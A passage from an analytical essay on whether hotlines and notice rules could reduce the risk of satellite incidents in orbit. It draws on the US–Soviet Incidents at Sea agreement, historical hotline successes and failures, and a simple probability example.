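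If the inspector is already 1 km away and suddenly closes at 10 m/s, it arrives in 100 seconds, too soon for a diplomatic call to help. The call should have come days or weeks earlier, when the inspector parked there. A call could still matter after a collision, when American leaders would be trying to work out whether the loss of the satellite was an accident or the start of a larger attack. For that call to help, the line would have to be open already and reach someone with authority to speak.

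### Lessons from the Incidents at Sea agreement

The American and Soviet navies faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Their ships and aircraft shadowed each other, practiced attacks on each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1972 John Warner, then secretary of the US Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow, a decade before he and Nunn proposed the risk reduction centers.

The agreement allowed surveillance but required ships watching others to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and not to endanger or embarrass them. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or launch objects towards them. They had to use agreed signals to show their intentions, and each side would normally give three to five days' notice of activities that endangered ships or aircraft. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans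 refused, and the agreement left the distance to commanders' judgment.

Serious incidents became less frequent afterwards. Better relations in the early 1970s were probably part of the reason, but the agreement also had practical strengths. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review incidents, even when relations were bad. The agreement couldn't stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed the Americans' right to be there.

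Several of the features that helped at sea have no equivalent in orbit:

| At sea | In orbit |
|---|---|
| Captains could see each other's ships and signal directly | Nobody is aboard, and the operators may not know whom to call |
| Long-standing rules settled which ship gave way | No general right-of-way rule exists |
| A crew could see a gun turn towards it | Outsiders can rarely tell a weapon from a robotic arm or antenna |
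| A ship could turn away within minutes at little cost | A satellite spends propellant it cannot easily replace |

The advance notice and the yearly meeting would transfer well to orbit, because neither depends on anyone seeing the other craft. The ban on launching objects towards passing ships would also be useful, since trackers can see an object released at high speed.

China may resist a space version of the safety rules used at sea. Chinese officials have long argued that such rules mainly help American ships and aircraft spy near China's coast, and have compared them to a seat belt for a speeding driver. That objection is weaker in orbit because China now has its own inspector satellites, so each country watches the other, much as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972.

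### Ignored calls and false messages

Skeptics have plenty of evidence. China refused a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. According to a Times article by Larisa Brown that InoSMI translated as *Россия игнорирует британских военных* (2026), Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, last took a call from his British counterpart in September 2022. He has since declined requests with polite notes saying he was too busy. A hotline between the British defense ministry and a Russian operations center still exists, but the two sides use it less than before the war.

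The two sides also disagree about whether the existing lines are good enough. In October 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko told RIA Novosti that Russia and NATO have an emergency channel and use it when necessary. A month later, American envoy Jared Kushner was still calling for emergency hotlines between Russia, NATO and Europe once the war ends, according to Kommersant.

Governments have lied through trusted channels too. In 1962, Soviet officials privately assured the Kennedy administration that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba. In October 2022, Russia's defense minister phoned his British counterpart to warn that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb", a claim Britain, France and the United States judged false.

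But calls have also worked when the caller needed only to explain a movement. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that it was sending carrier aircraft towards the fighting to investigate the attack. Soviet leaders could otherwise have mistaken the flight for American intervention against Egypt. This is probably the closest historical precedent for explaining an alarming maneuver in orbit.

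A message also has to reach the people watching the sensors. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

Routine calls about collisions would make an unanswered call more informative, because harmless operators would answer more often. Suppose American officers think an approach has a 1 percent chance of being hostile, and that a hostile operator would ignore 90 percent of calls. If harmless operators ignore 80 percent of calls, an unanswered call raises the estimate only to 1.1 percent. If they ignore just 10 percent, it raises the estimate to 8.3 percent. But an unanswered call would then also cause more alarm when the only problem was a slow official or a broken line.
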